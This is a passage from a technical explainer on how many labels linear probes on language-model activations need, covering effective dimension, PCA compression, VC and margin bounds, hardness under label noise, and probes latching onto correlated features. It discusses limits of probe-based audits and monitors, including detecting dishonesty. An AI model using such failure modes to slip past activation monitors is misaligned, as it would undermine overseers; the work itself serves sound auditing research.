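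Too few labels can also make a concept look more weakly represented than it is. With 100 labels the probe is only 72% accurate, although 97.7% is possible from the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a similar effect with 5,376-dimensional activations from a language model. One control score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training worlds to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A poor result from a few hundred examples in a space that wide is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

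### Extra dimensions that help

Doubling $d$ hurt the probe because we kept $\|\mu\|$ fixed, so the 4,096 new coordinates contained only noise. If the new coordinates instead separate the classes as well as the old ones do, $\|\mu\|^2$ doubles from 4 to 8. With 1,000 labels, the angle then stays at 45 degrees and the accuracy rises from 92% to 97.7%. For a given number of labels, the angle depends on the ratio $d/\|\mu\|^2$, which can be lower in a wider model than in a narrow one.

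Probes seem to need fewer labels on larger language models, at least for some concepts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on each of 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. One task was to distinguish true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer. They defined error as 1 minus AUROC and estimated the lowest error each model's probe would reach with unlimited labels. A probe that read every layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from the error of random guessing to this minimum. The same kind of probe needed only 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model. In terms of the two-cluster model, the larger language model may separate true and false statements widely enough to more than offset its greater width. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

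Wu and Wei also compared two probes on the same models. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token at a single layer has 3,584 weights, and the all-layer probe has 100,352. The smaller probe approached its floor with fewer labels, but on Qwen2.5 the larger one overtook it once labels were plentiful. We would expect this if the other layers add both signal and noise. But the all-layer probe also reads every token, which may explain some of its advantage.

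### Uneven variance

The two-cluster model is pessimistic in assuming that activations vary equally in all directions. In real models a small number of directions usually carry most of the variance. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be the variances within each class along the principal components, and let $v$ be the variance along $\mu$. The same calculation as before gives

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{v\|\mu\|^2 + \frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}\right).$$

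The number of coordinates no longer appears, except through the variances. A common measure of the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as a single direction comes to dominate.

Suppose 64 of the 4,096 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001. The effective dimension is then 72. If the concept lies along one of the 64 large directions and $\|\mu\|$ is again 2, a difference-of-means probe with 100 labels is 97% accurate and 22 degrees from the true direction. In the original example, a probe with 100 labels was 72% accurate and 73 degrees from the true direction.

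A low effective dimension doesn't help if the concept lies in one of the 4,032 low-variance directions. Suppose $\|\mu\|$ is only 0.1 and the concept lies along a direction with variance 0.001. The centres are then 3.2 standard deviations from the best boundary, so a perfect probe would be 99.9% accurate. But a difference-of-means probe with 10,000 labels is only 55% accurate, even though it is 40 degrees from the true direction. In the original example, a probe 45 degrees away was 92% accurate. Most of the new probe's remaining error is in the 64 large directions, where activations vary so much that a small error in the weights affects the probe's output more than the concept does. A probe therefore needs fewer labels to become accurate than to find the right direction only if the concept isn't hidden beneath much larger variation.

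Dividing each direction by its standard deviation removes this problem, and 100 labels then give 92% accuracy on the low-variance concept. But rescaling also makes all 4,096 directions count equally, so if the concept lies along a high-variance direction, accuracy with 100 labels drops from 97% back to 72%. Neither method is better for every concept. Rescaling helped Balp-Straffon and colleagues detect whether a model would obey its system prompt or the user, as we would expect if much of the difference between the classes lay in low-variance directions.

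### Penalties and leading components

Most researchers restrain the probe without deciding in advance which directions to trust. A penalty on large weights does this gradually. In linear regression with a squared penalty of strength $\rho$, called ridge regression, the signal recovered along a principal component with variance $b$ in the training data shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{b}{b+\rho}.$$

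With $\rho$ = 0.1, the probe keeps 91% of the signal along a component with variance 1 and only 1% along one with variance 0.001. Logistic regression has no equally simple formula, but a squared penalty has a similar effect on it.

Projecting the activations onto the $m$ leading components is the all-or-nothing version, since it keeps everything along those components and discards the rest. In the example above, keeping 64 components would preserve a concept in a large direction but remove one in a small direction, however many labels the researcher had.

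The best penalty therefore depends on where the concept lies, which the researcher usually doesn't know. Researchers commonly try several penalty strengths and compare the results on examples outside the training set. For example, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a logistic probe with a squared penalty whose strength was tuned on a separate development set.

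### Learning the components from unlabelled activations

Finding the leading components doesn't require labels, so a researcher can find them by running the model on as much unlabelled text as computing time allows, and save the labelled examples for fitting the probe. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, worked out when this is worthwhile.

In their model, the first stage computes the $m$ leading principal components of $n_u$ unlabelled activations. The second fits an ordinary linear regression to $n$ labelled activations, after projecting them onto those components. The label is a number instead of a class,

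$$y = w^* \cdot h + \xi,$$

where $w^*$ contains the true weights and $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Activations are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction except one, called the spike, which has variance $\lambda$. The spike may differ between the labelled and unlabelled data. The results are exact in the limit where $d$, $m$, $n$ and $n_u$ all grow in fixed proportions.

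In this limit, the squared distance between the fitted and true weights is

$$\|w^*\|^2\,(\text{missing} + \text{leaked}) + \frac{\min(m/n,\,1)}{|m/n - 1|}\,\big(\|w^*\|^2 s^2 + \sigma^2\big).$$

The missing signal is the share of $w^*$ that the probe can't recover, either because the projection removed it or because there are too few labels to determine it. The leaked signal arises when a discarded direction is correlated with a retained one. The regression then attributes the effects of both to the retained direction, although this error was small in the cases Njaradi and colleagues examined. The last term, the variance, comes from noise in the labels and from the part of the discarded signal, $s^2$, that acts like noise.

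The fraction in front of the variance grows without limit as $m$ approaches $n$. With 1,000 labels, it is 1 for 500 components, 9 for 900 and 99 for 990. At exactly 1,000 components, the regression has as many unknown weights as equations, so it must reproduce the noise in every label, often with enormous weights. With more components than labels, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the method chooses the smallest. The fraction then falls from its peak, reaching 1 again at 2,000 components, which is an example of double descent.

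If unlabelled data are unlimited and have the same distribution as the labelled data, the formula for prediction error is simple as long as $m < n$:

$$\frac{\|w^*\|^2(1-r^2)(1-m/d) + \sigma^2}{1 - m/n},$$

where $r^2$ is the share of the squared length of $w^*$ that lies along the spike. Adding components lowers the numerator, because less signal is missing, but it also lowers the denominator. We can see the balance by taking $d$ = 4,096, $\lambda$ = 5, $\|w^*\|^2$ = 9, $r^2$ = 0.75 and $\sigma^2$ = 1. A probe that always predicts zero has an error of 37, and even the true weights have an error of 1. The theory of Njaradi and colleagues gives:

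| Components kept | Error with 1,000 labels | Error with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 500 | 5.95 | 3.13 |
| 900 | 27.56 | 3.03 |
| 2,000 | 6.73 | 2.69 |
| 4,096 | 9.55 | 1.69 |

With 1,000 labels, keeping one component works better than keeping any larger number in the table, even though it discards a quarter of the squared length of $w^*$. A probe with 10,000 labels has enough data to estimate all 4,096 weights.

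When there are more labels than dimensions, dropping the last few components raises the error if

$$\frac dn < \frac{S(1-r^2)}{1+S(1-r^2)}, \qquad S = \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

In the example, $S$ is 9, so a researcher should keep every component once there are more than about 5,900 labels. If the labels are noisier and $S$ is 1, this threshold rises to about 20,500. Compression also helps more when the concept is better aligned with the spike.

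Compression can fail if there are too few unlabelled activations to find the spike. In the limit, the first component contains no information about the spike unless $d/n_u$ is below $(\lambda-1)^2$. For 4,096 dimensions and $\lambda$ = 5, the threshold is 256 unlabelled activations, but for $\lambda$ = 1.1 it is about 410,000. When labelled and unlabelled data were both scarce, Njaradi and colleagues found that keeping nearly all the components was best.

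They also analysed ridge regression, where a penalty removes the sharp peak and a stronger penalty shrinks the range of cases in which projection helps. A researcher who already tunes the penalty therefore gains less from also choosing $m$. The difference-of-means probe has no such peak because it computes its weights by simple averaging instead of solving for them.

### Compression in pretrained language models

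Njaradi and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-70M, a language model that has 512-dimensional activations and whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They took last-token activations from the final layer and computed their principal components on up to 102,400 passages of general text. They trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, using from 100 to 67,349 training labels.

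With small training sets, the probes usually did best with an intermediate number of components. At 2,000 labels, later checkpoints of the model benefited from stronger compression. With the largest training sets, accuracy kept rising as components were added, so compression was unnecessary. These results agree with the theory. At around 100 labels, the best number of components was high again but varied a lot between runs. Njaradi and colleagues attribute the high values to sentiment being poorly aligned with the leading components.

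They report that probes with a tuned number of components always did at least as well as probes on the full activation. This result was almost inevitable, because the full 512 dimensions were among the options and they used the same 872 sentences both to choose the number of components and to measure accuracy.

The best number of components varied far too much between tasks for a fixed rule to work. The figures below are averages over training-set sizes and stages of training, with components computed from general text.

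| Task | Best $m$, Pythia-70M ($d$ = 512) | Best $m$, Pythia-410M ($d$ = 1,024) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (MNLI) | 432 | 839 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 327 | 602 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 35 | 62 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 14 | 61 |

A small best $m$ could mean that the leading components contain the concept, or that the probe finds so little signal that more components mainly add noise. The datasets also differ in size, and the two with the fewest examples here, MRPC and CoLA, have the smallest best $m$.

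Njaradi and colleagues tested the theory more directly by replacing some of the training labels with random ones. With 80% of the labels replaced, the best number of components, averaged over nine tasks, fell from 185 to 99 in the smaller model and from 321 to 147 in the larger one, using components computed from the labelled examples. The theory predicts a fall because noisier labels make each additional weight harder to estimate. For the smallest dataset, with 634 training examples, the best number rose, which they attribute to unreliable measurements.

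### Probes that estimate a covariance

Probes with curved boundaries can have far more parameters than linear ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes a quadratic probe that gives a weight to every product of two coordinates. At $d$ = 4,096 it would have 8.4 million parameters, and even at 768 dimensions, training it required more compute than the study had available. The extra flexibility may also help little. For telling singular from plural words at $d$ = 512, a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.919, and adding only the squares of the coordinates raised it to 0.920.

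An earlier quadratic probe had problems with far fewer dimensions. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) studied which coordinates of BERT and fastText vectors encode grammatical properties such as tense and number. Training a new probe for every combination of coordinates would have taken too long, so they fitted a normal distribution to the vectors for each value of a property, such as past or present tense, and classified words by Bayes' rule. Once such a distribution has been fitted to all the coordinates, the distribution for any subset can be read off without further training.

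The probe has to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each grammatical value. That matrix has 1,275 distinct entries with 50 coordinates and 295,296 with all 768 of BERT's coordinates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues included grammatical values with as few as 100 different words, so they had to combine the data with a prior assumption about the covariance to get a usable estimate.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added coordinates one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the probe on validation data. For some properties, the estimated information rose at first and then began to fall. True information can't fall when a coordinate is added, since one could always ignore it. They gave two explanations for the drop, overfitting and real vectors not being normally distributed. They therefore reported the highest estimate from any subset of the chosen coordinates. By this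 measure, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates were enough to capture most of what they could extract about a typical property, and about 10 were enough for fastText.

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, measured how bad the problem becomes with more coordinates. They tested the Gaussian probe on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, using random subsets of BERT's coordinates. On their scale, 1 means that the probe removes all uncertainty about the property, and 0 means that it removes none. The Gaussian probe's average was −0.15 with 10 coordinates, −3.97 with 100 and −1,067 with all 768. A linear probe rose from −0.28 to 0.78 over the same range. (Its poor start is partly an artefact, because they trained it on all the coordinates and then set the unused ones to zero.)

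Despite its average score of −1,067, the Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate than the new probes that Stańczak and colleagues proposed. The score was low because the information estimate depends on the probability that a probe gives to the correct answer, and the Gaussian probe was severely overconfident. Small errors in its covariance matrices add up over hundreds of coordinates, so when it was wrong, it could give the correct answer a probability of almost zero. Adding dimensions therefore harmed this probe's probabilities far more than its accuracy. Scores also varied widely between properties, with a standard deviation of 2,420.

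## What has been proved about probing in the worst case?

An auditor may not want to assume that a model's activations form neat clusters. Worst-case theorems assume nothing about the activations, and they show that the number of labels a probe then needs is at least proportional to $d$. If some labels are wrong in an unfavorable pattern, even many labels may not be enough, because finding a good linear probe can take an impractical amount of computation. Both results concern detection on data from the same source as the training set.

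*The Probe Paradigm* (Rege, 2024), a paper at a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI, tries to establish limits of this kind for generative models. The abstract describes a formal framework for probes and claims results on the number of examples a probe needs, on probing in high-dimensional spaces, and on "significant limitations" in the worst case. Rege concludes that a comprehensive audit of a complex generative model might be hard even with access to its internal representations (white-box access). The abstract contains no definitions, theorem statements or proofs, so these claims need to be checked before they can be relied on as bounds. Standard learning theory does have exact results on the same questions.

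### The VC dimension of a linear probe

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if it can produce every possible labelling of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that knowing the labels of half the points in such a set gives us no information about the other half, because whatever labels we choose for the rest, some classifier in the class fits both them and the known labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

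Linear classifiers with a threshold in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of $d+1$. This follows from Cover's count of separable labellings if we treat the threshold as one more coordinate. The count includes every labelling of $d+1$ points in general position, but only $2^{d+2} - 2$ of the $2^{d+2}$ labellings of $d+2$ such points. In the plane, for example, a line can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but it can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings of a square's corners, because no line has one diagonal pair on each side. A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has a VC dimension of 4,097.

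### How many labels a guarantee requires

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, considered a learner that has to succeed for every distribution of inputs and every concept in a class. Success means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's classifier has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new examples. The training labels are all correct. They proved that if the class has VC dimension $V \ge 2$, with $\varepsilon \le 1/8$ and $\delta \le 1/100$, the number of training examples must satisfy

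$$n \ge \frac{V-1}{32\,\varepsilon}.$$

For linear concepts, $V - 1 = d$, so with 4,096 dimensions and an error of 1%, the learner needs at least 12,800 labelled examples. The bound holds even with unlimited computing power. It depends on the class of possible concepts and not on the type of probe, so replacing the linear probe with a neural network doesn't avoid it.

The proof constructs a distribution in which most of what must be learned lies in points the learner rarely sees. We take $d+1$ points that hyperplanes can shatter, give one of them probability $1 - 8\varepsilon$, and divide the remaining probability equally among the others. In the example, the common activation appears in 92% of draws and each of the 4,096 rare ones appears about once in 51,200 draws. A training set of 12,800 examples contains about 1,024 draws of rare activations, including repeats, so more than 3,000 of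 the rare activations are missing. If we label each rare activation by tossing a coin, the learner can only guess the missing labels and gets half of them wrong on average, which gives an expected error of about 3%.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues turn this average into a statement about a single concept. If the training set contains at most half of the rare points, the error averaged over all labellings is at least $2\varepsilon$, so at least one labelling must give the learner an average error that large. The error can't exceed $8\varepsilon$, the total probability of the rare points. To average $2\varepsilon$, it must therefore exceed $\varepsilon$ more than one time in seven. With 12,800 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a training set almost never contains more than half of the rare points.

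The factor of 32 makes the bound conservative. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which raises the minimum in the example to about 34,000. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues mention a version for the expected error, which requires about 75,000 examples to guarantee an average error of 1%. A bound in the lecture notes *Margin Theory* (Abernethy and LeJeune, 2015) implies that, for some distribution, a learner with 25,600 examples has less than one chance in $10^{37}$ of reaching 1% error.

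A number of labels proportional to $d$ is also nearly enough. Any linear classifier that fits the training data perfectly reaches error $\varepsilon$ after a number of examples on the order of $\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$, plus a smaller term for $\delta$. More examples are needed if no linear classifier is perfect and the goal is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a theorem for this case in which the number of examples grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, so cutting the excess error from 10% to 1% takes about a hundred times as many labels, rather than about ten times as many.

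Researchers can reduce the number of labeled examples they need only by making further assumptions. For example, assuming that the concept is linear in the 64 leading principal components reduces the VC dimension of the class to 65, and the minimum number of examples for 1% error drops from 12,800 to 200.

### Label noise and computation

If annotators make mistakes, or if the concept isn't quite linear, there may be no hyperplane that fits all the labels. The natural goal is then the hyperplane that gets the most of them right. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved that even a very weak version of this goal is out of reach in general. Their examples have coordinates that are all 0 or 1, and a monomial is a rule such as "coordinate 3 is 1 and coordinate 7 is 0", which a linear classifier can always express. Their theorem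 is:

For any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that labels a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the given examples correctly, even when some monomial agrees with a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of them.

For $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, finding a linear classifier that is right on 51% of the examples is NP-hard, even when one that is right on 99% exists. A method that always did this quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Getting 50% is trivial, because either always answering "yes" or always answering "no" is right on at least half of the examples.

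The proof converts an NP-hard problem into labelled examples. The problem is to assign values to the points of a network so that they satisfy as many constraints as possible. Each assignment corresponds to a simple rule that uses one coordinate per point, and if a good assignment exists, its rule classifies nearly all the examples correctly. But the positive and negative examples come from distributions with the same averages, correlations, and third and fourth moments, so a weighted sum that spreads its weight over many coordinates has almost the same distribution for both classes. A linear classifier can therefore beat guessing only by relying heavily on a few coordinates, and anyone who found those coordinates could use them to find a partial solution to the original problem.

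Theorists call this kind of label noise adversarial because the errors can follow any pattern, including one with no adversary behind it, such as annotators consistently misreading sarcasm. Efficient algorithms do exist for the easier case where each label flips independently with the same probability. If no labels are wrong, linear programming finds a perfect classifier.

The problem remains hard even when the learner may output any kind of classifier, not just a linear one. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, proved this assuming that a certain cryptosystem is secure, but only for noise so heavy that the labels are nearly random. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, proved a stronger result for such learners under a different assumption about which problems are hard on average.

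The computational problem is often easy for wide activations, because linear programming can generally fit every label, including the wrong ones, when there are no more examples than dimensions. The hardness result matters once examples outnumber dimensions. Logistic regression still runs quickly then, because it minimises something other than the number of mistakes, but on a hard dataset its solution could be little better than guessing. So if a probe fails, the auditor can't conclude that no linear probe would succeed.

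### Margins in place of dimensions

A different assumption removes $d$ from the bound. Suppose that every activation $h_i$ has length at most $R$ and that some hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes with a margin of at least $\gamma$. This means that some unit vector $u$ satisfies $t_i\,(u \cdot h_i) \ge \gamma$ for every example, where $t_i = \pm 1$ is the label.

The perceptron, one of the oldest learning algorithms, shows why the dimension drops out. It starts with $w = 0$ and goes through the examples repeatedly, adding $t_i h_i$ to $w$ whenever $w$ gets example $i$ wrong. Each correction raises $w \cdot u$ by at least $\gamma$ and raises $\|w\|^2$ by at most $R^2$. After $M$ corrections,

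$$M\gamma \le w \cdot u \le \|w\| \le R\sqrt{M}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

To get from corrections to accuracy, we draw $n+1$ examples, leave one out for testing and train on the others. If the omitted example would never have caused a correction, leaving it out changes nothing, and the final $w$ classifies it correctly. At most $R^2/\gamma^2$ of the examples can cause corrections. The expected error on a new example is therefore at most

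$$\frac{R^2}{\gamma^2\,(n+1)}.$$

If the margin is a tenth of the radius, about 10,000 labels guarantee an expected error of at most 1%, whether the activation has a hundred coordinates or a million. Real classes usually overlap a little, and some versions of the bound allow for this. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives one that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the fraction of training points with that margin, the number of training points and the probability of failure.

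The margin bound doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the rare points have tiny margins. If $k$ activations of length $R$ are all perpendicular, the widest margin for any labelling of them is $R/\sqrt{k}$. With 4,096 perpendicular activations, $R^2/\gamma^2$ is at least 4,096, so the margin bound again grows with the dimension.

Dimension can also affect a margin bound through $R$. In the two-cluster model, where each of 4,096 coordinates has noise of variance 1, a typical activation has a squared length of about 4,100. If we take the distance of 2 from each centre to the boundary as a rough margin, $R^2/\gamma^2$ is about 1,025, and doubling the number of noisy coordinates roughly doubles this ratio. If only 64 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001, the ratio is about 18. A margin bound is therefore useful for high-dimensional activations only if most of the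 extra coordinates vary little or also help to separate the classes.

### What an auditor can check

A researcher can measure $R$ and $\gamma$ on labelled activations, but the margin is informative only if it is several times larger than random labels would produce. Random labels on 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions would also have a margin, of about $R/32$ if the activations are nearly perpendicular. At that margin the bound on the error is about 1, so it guarantees nothing about the probe's accuracy.

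Testing the finished probe on fresh examples is more direct. By Hoeffding's inequality, which *Notes and Solutions to Mohri's Foundations of Machine Learning* states for a single fixed classifier, the error on $m$ fresh examples differs from the true error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, whatever the dimension. With 738 fresh examples, an auditor can be 95% confident that the measured accuracy is within five percentage points of the true accuracy. An auditor who uses the same examples to pick the best of 32 layers needs only about 1,430. The lower bound of 12,800 applies to guarantees made before seeing any results, so a probe trained on 300 examples may still be excellent, and a test of modest size will show whether it is.

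Such a test depends on the fresh examples coming from the same distribution as the inputs that matter, which an auditor usually can't verify. High overall accuracy also doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare inputs, which may be the ones an audit is meant to catch. With 12,800 training examples, the learner in the earlier example is about 97% accurate overall but only about 61% accurate on the rare activations. Real concepts are probably easier to learn, because rare examples of the same concept tend to resemble one another, whereas in the worst-case construction examples of one kind provide no information about the others. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from very few positive examples. On average, the probes performed better when trained with many negative examples than with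 equal numbers of each.

The lower bound also assumes that examples arrive at random, whereas an auditor with access to the model can often choose its inputs. If the auditor in the example could produce the rare activations on demand, labelling 3,072 of them would reduce the expected error to 1%, while random sampling would require about 71,000 examples. The number of labels needed still grows in proportion to $d$, but it no longer depends on how rare the points are.

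The theorem establishes that every learner fails on some distribution, but not that the activations of any trained model have such a distribution. Wu and Wei's probe on the largest Qwen2.5 model learned a good deal from a few hundred labels, which would be hard to explain if each activation's label were unrelated to the others. Research on a related problem, auditing a model through explanations of its decisions, has found a similar gap between theory and practice. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that checking whether such explanations are consistent can take a very large number of queries in high dimensions. *XAudit* (2022) also derives high worst-case query counts for audits that use explanations, but in its experiments the average audit needed significantly fewer queries.

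## Why does a probe use features that merely accompany the concept?

Training adjusts a probe's weights to separate the labelled examples, and a feature that tends to occur with the concept can help with that as much as the concept itself. A wide activation may contain hundreds of such features, and together they can outweigh the concept. Collecting more labels reduces the random error in the probe's weights, but it doesn't stop the probe from using these features.

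Often a probe uses features that accompany the concept because they raise its accuracy. Suppose the coordinate that encodes the concept equals the label (±1) plus normal noise with variance 1. A probe on this coordinate alone is right 84% of the time. If a second coordinate merely accompanies the concept but follows the label equally well, with independent noise, the best probe adds the two and is right 92% of the time. If the second coordinate then stops following the label and is centred on +1 or −1 at random, the same probe is right only 71% of the time, although a probe on the concept coordinate alone would still be right 84% of the time.

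### Correlated features that add no accuracy

A probe may use a correlated feature even if it has no accuracy to gain. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for the max-margin classifier under three assumptions:

1. The coordinates of the activation fall into two groups, $h = (c, a)$. Changing the concept changes $c$ but not $a$.
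2. The concept's own coordinates separate the classes, so some weights $v$ satisfy $t_i\,(v \cdot c_i) > 0$ for every training example, where $t_i = \pm 1$ is the label.
3. Consider the best probe that uses only $c$, and call the training examples nearest to its boundary the margin points. Some unit vector $u$ satisfies $t_i\,(u \cdot a_i) > 0$ for all of them.

They also assume that the boundary passes through the origin, and they conclude in Lemma 3.1 that the max-margin probe has the form $w_c \cdot c + w_a \cdot a$ with $w_a \ne 0$.

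The proof starts from the best probe that uses only $c$, with weights $w_c$ scaled so that $t_i\,(w_c \cdot c_i) = 1$ at the margin points. We then tilt it by a small angle $\varphi$:

$$w_\varphi = \big(\cos\varphi\; w_c,\;\; \sin\varphi\,\lVert w_c\rVert\, u\big).$$

The new weights have the same length as the old ones, so we can compare distances from the boundary by comparing scores. For a margin point, the score times the label is now

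$$\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi\,\lVert w_c\rVert\; t_i\,(u \cdot a_i).$$

The first term falls by only about $\varphi^2/2$, while the second grows in proportion to $\varphi$. A small tilt therefore moves the boundary away from every margin point. The other examples started farther away, so a small enough tilt leaves them outside the old margin. The tilted probe has a wider margin, so the original was not the max-margin classifier.

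In two dimensions, we can plot the concept on the horizontal axis and the correlated feature on the vertical axis. Positive examples lie to the right of the vertical axis and negative ones to the left, so this axis is a boundary that separates them using the concept alone. Suppose the nearest examples are a positive one at $(1, 0.5)$ and a negative one at $(-1, -0.5)$. Turning the boundary anticlockwise by 27 degrees increases its distance from both, from 1 to 1.12. A positive example at $(3, -2)$ has the wrong sign on the correlated feature, but it is too far from the boundary to prevent this.

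A positive example at $(1, -0.5)$ would make the max-margin probe ignore the correlated feature, because any tilt would bring the boundary closer to either this example or the other two. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the concept has a single coordinate, the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient. A difference-of-means probe would still use the correlated feature, since a single exception hardly changes an average.

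The third assumption is easier to satisfy in a wide activation. If $a$ has at least as many coordinates as there are margin points, and those coordinates are in general position, Cover's theorem guarantees a suitable $u$ for any labels, even if the coordinates are unrelated to the concept. A max-margin probe on a wide activation will therefore almost always put some weight on irrelevant coordinates. But the lemma gives no lower bound on that weight, and a tiny weight would do little harm.

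### Companion coordinates

The weight on correlated features can become very large when there are many of them. Let one coordinate equal the label, and let $k$ companion coordinates equal it too throughout the training data. Every example then satisfies

$$t_i\,(w \cdot h_i) = w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_k,$$

so the max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights for which this total is at least 1. Equal weights achieve it, each $1/(k+1)$. The margin is $\sqrt{k+1}$, compared with 1 for the concept coordinate alone, and the cosine between the probe and the concept axis is $1/\sqrt{k+1}$.

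With 99 companions, the cosine is 0.1. If the companions become random at test time, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the concept contributes 1 to the total and the companions contribute a random number with a standard deviation of about 10. Accuracy falls from 100% to about 54%, if we settle ties by tossing a coin.

| Companions $k$ | Cosine with the concept axis | Angle | Accuracy with random companions |
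|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 75% |
| 9 | 0.32 | 72° | 62% |
| 99 | 0.10 | 84° | 54% |
| 999 | 0.03 | 88° | 51% |

More labels from the same source wouldn't help, because every new example repeats the same pattern. Changing the training method wouldn't help much either. The difference of means and logistic regression with a squared penalty both give the same direction. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that neural networks trained on squared error also learn such shortcuts, so a preference for wide margins can't be the only cause. These training data don't distinguish the concept from the features that accompany it, so any remedy needs other data or further assumptions.

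### When the correlation has exceptions

When the correlation is imperfect, the effect of the exceptions depends on whether they occur in all the companions at once. Suppose the 99 companions are copies of a single property that disagrees with the label in 10% of training examples. The max-margin probe then gives them no weight, because any weight that increased the margin on the ordinary examples would reduce it by the same amount on the exceptions.

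If each companion instead fails to match the concept in 10% of examples, independently of the others, a majority vote among them is still almost always right. With 1,000 training examples, the cosine between the max-margin probe and the concept axis would be about 0.12 to 0.18. Accuracy would fall to 55–57% once the companions became random, so imperfect companions lower accuracy nearly as much as perfect ones.

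A classifier can rely mainly on a single correlated feature, even one with exceptions, if the other coordinates contain enough noise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, simulated inputs with 300 coordinates. One coordinate always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and the other 298 were random noise. A logistic classifier classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data where the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

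The classifier used the large feature for the ordinary examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. A classifier can memorise the exceptions by using the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, as weights. This moves the score of each exception in the direction of its label by an amount proportional to $d$, while the scores of the ordinary examples change only by random amounts that grow as $\sqrt{d}$. Memorising exceptions therefore becomes easier as the input dimension $d$ grows.

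Puli and colleagues turned this into a theorem about the max-margin classifier. Let $k$ now be the number of exceptions among $n$ training examples, and let $B$ be the size of the correlated feature relative to the reliable one. If $n$ is large enough, $k < n/10$,

$$d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n) \quad\text{and}\quad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

then with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ the classifier depends more on the correlated feature than on the reliable one. This can happen even with fewer dimensions than examples. The theorem gives no values for the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, so a researcher can't use it to check a particular probe. But the condition on $B$ is a reason to worry about real activations, where a few directions vary far more than the rest. A correlated feature in one of those directions needs only a small weight to have a large effect.

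### Detecting a concept that is absent

Kumar and colleagues tested how correlated features affect probes on four text datasets. Each dataset has a main task, which they trained a model to perform, and a separate concept for the probe to detect. In the synthetic dataset, the main task is to recognise sentences with number words such as "fifteen", and the concept is sentence length. In MultiNLI, the main task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "never". In one Twitter dataset, the main task is to detect user mentions, and the concept is the tweet writer's gender. In the other, the main task is to classify sentiment, and the concept is the writer's race. The researchers varied $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the main label and the concept label agree, between 0.5 (no correlation) and 1.

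In experiments on synthetic data and MultiNLI, the main-task model was trained only on examples with the same concept label, such as sentences without negation, so that it had no reason to learn the concept and its activations would lack it. A probe for the concept was right about half the time at $\kappa$ = 0.5, as expected if the concept is absent, but its accuracy rose with $\kappa$. The activations still contained the main-task label, and predicting the concept from that label is right in a share $\kappa$ of cases. If $\kappa$ is 0.8, a probe can therefore reach 80% accuracy without any information about the concept. Correlation also inflated accuracy when the concept was present. In that case, accuracy started at about 94.5% at $\kappa$ = 0.5 and rose as $\kappa$ increased.

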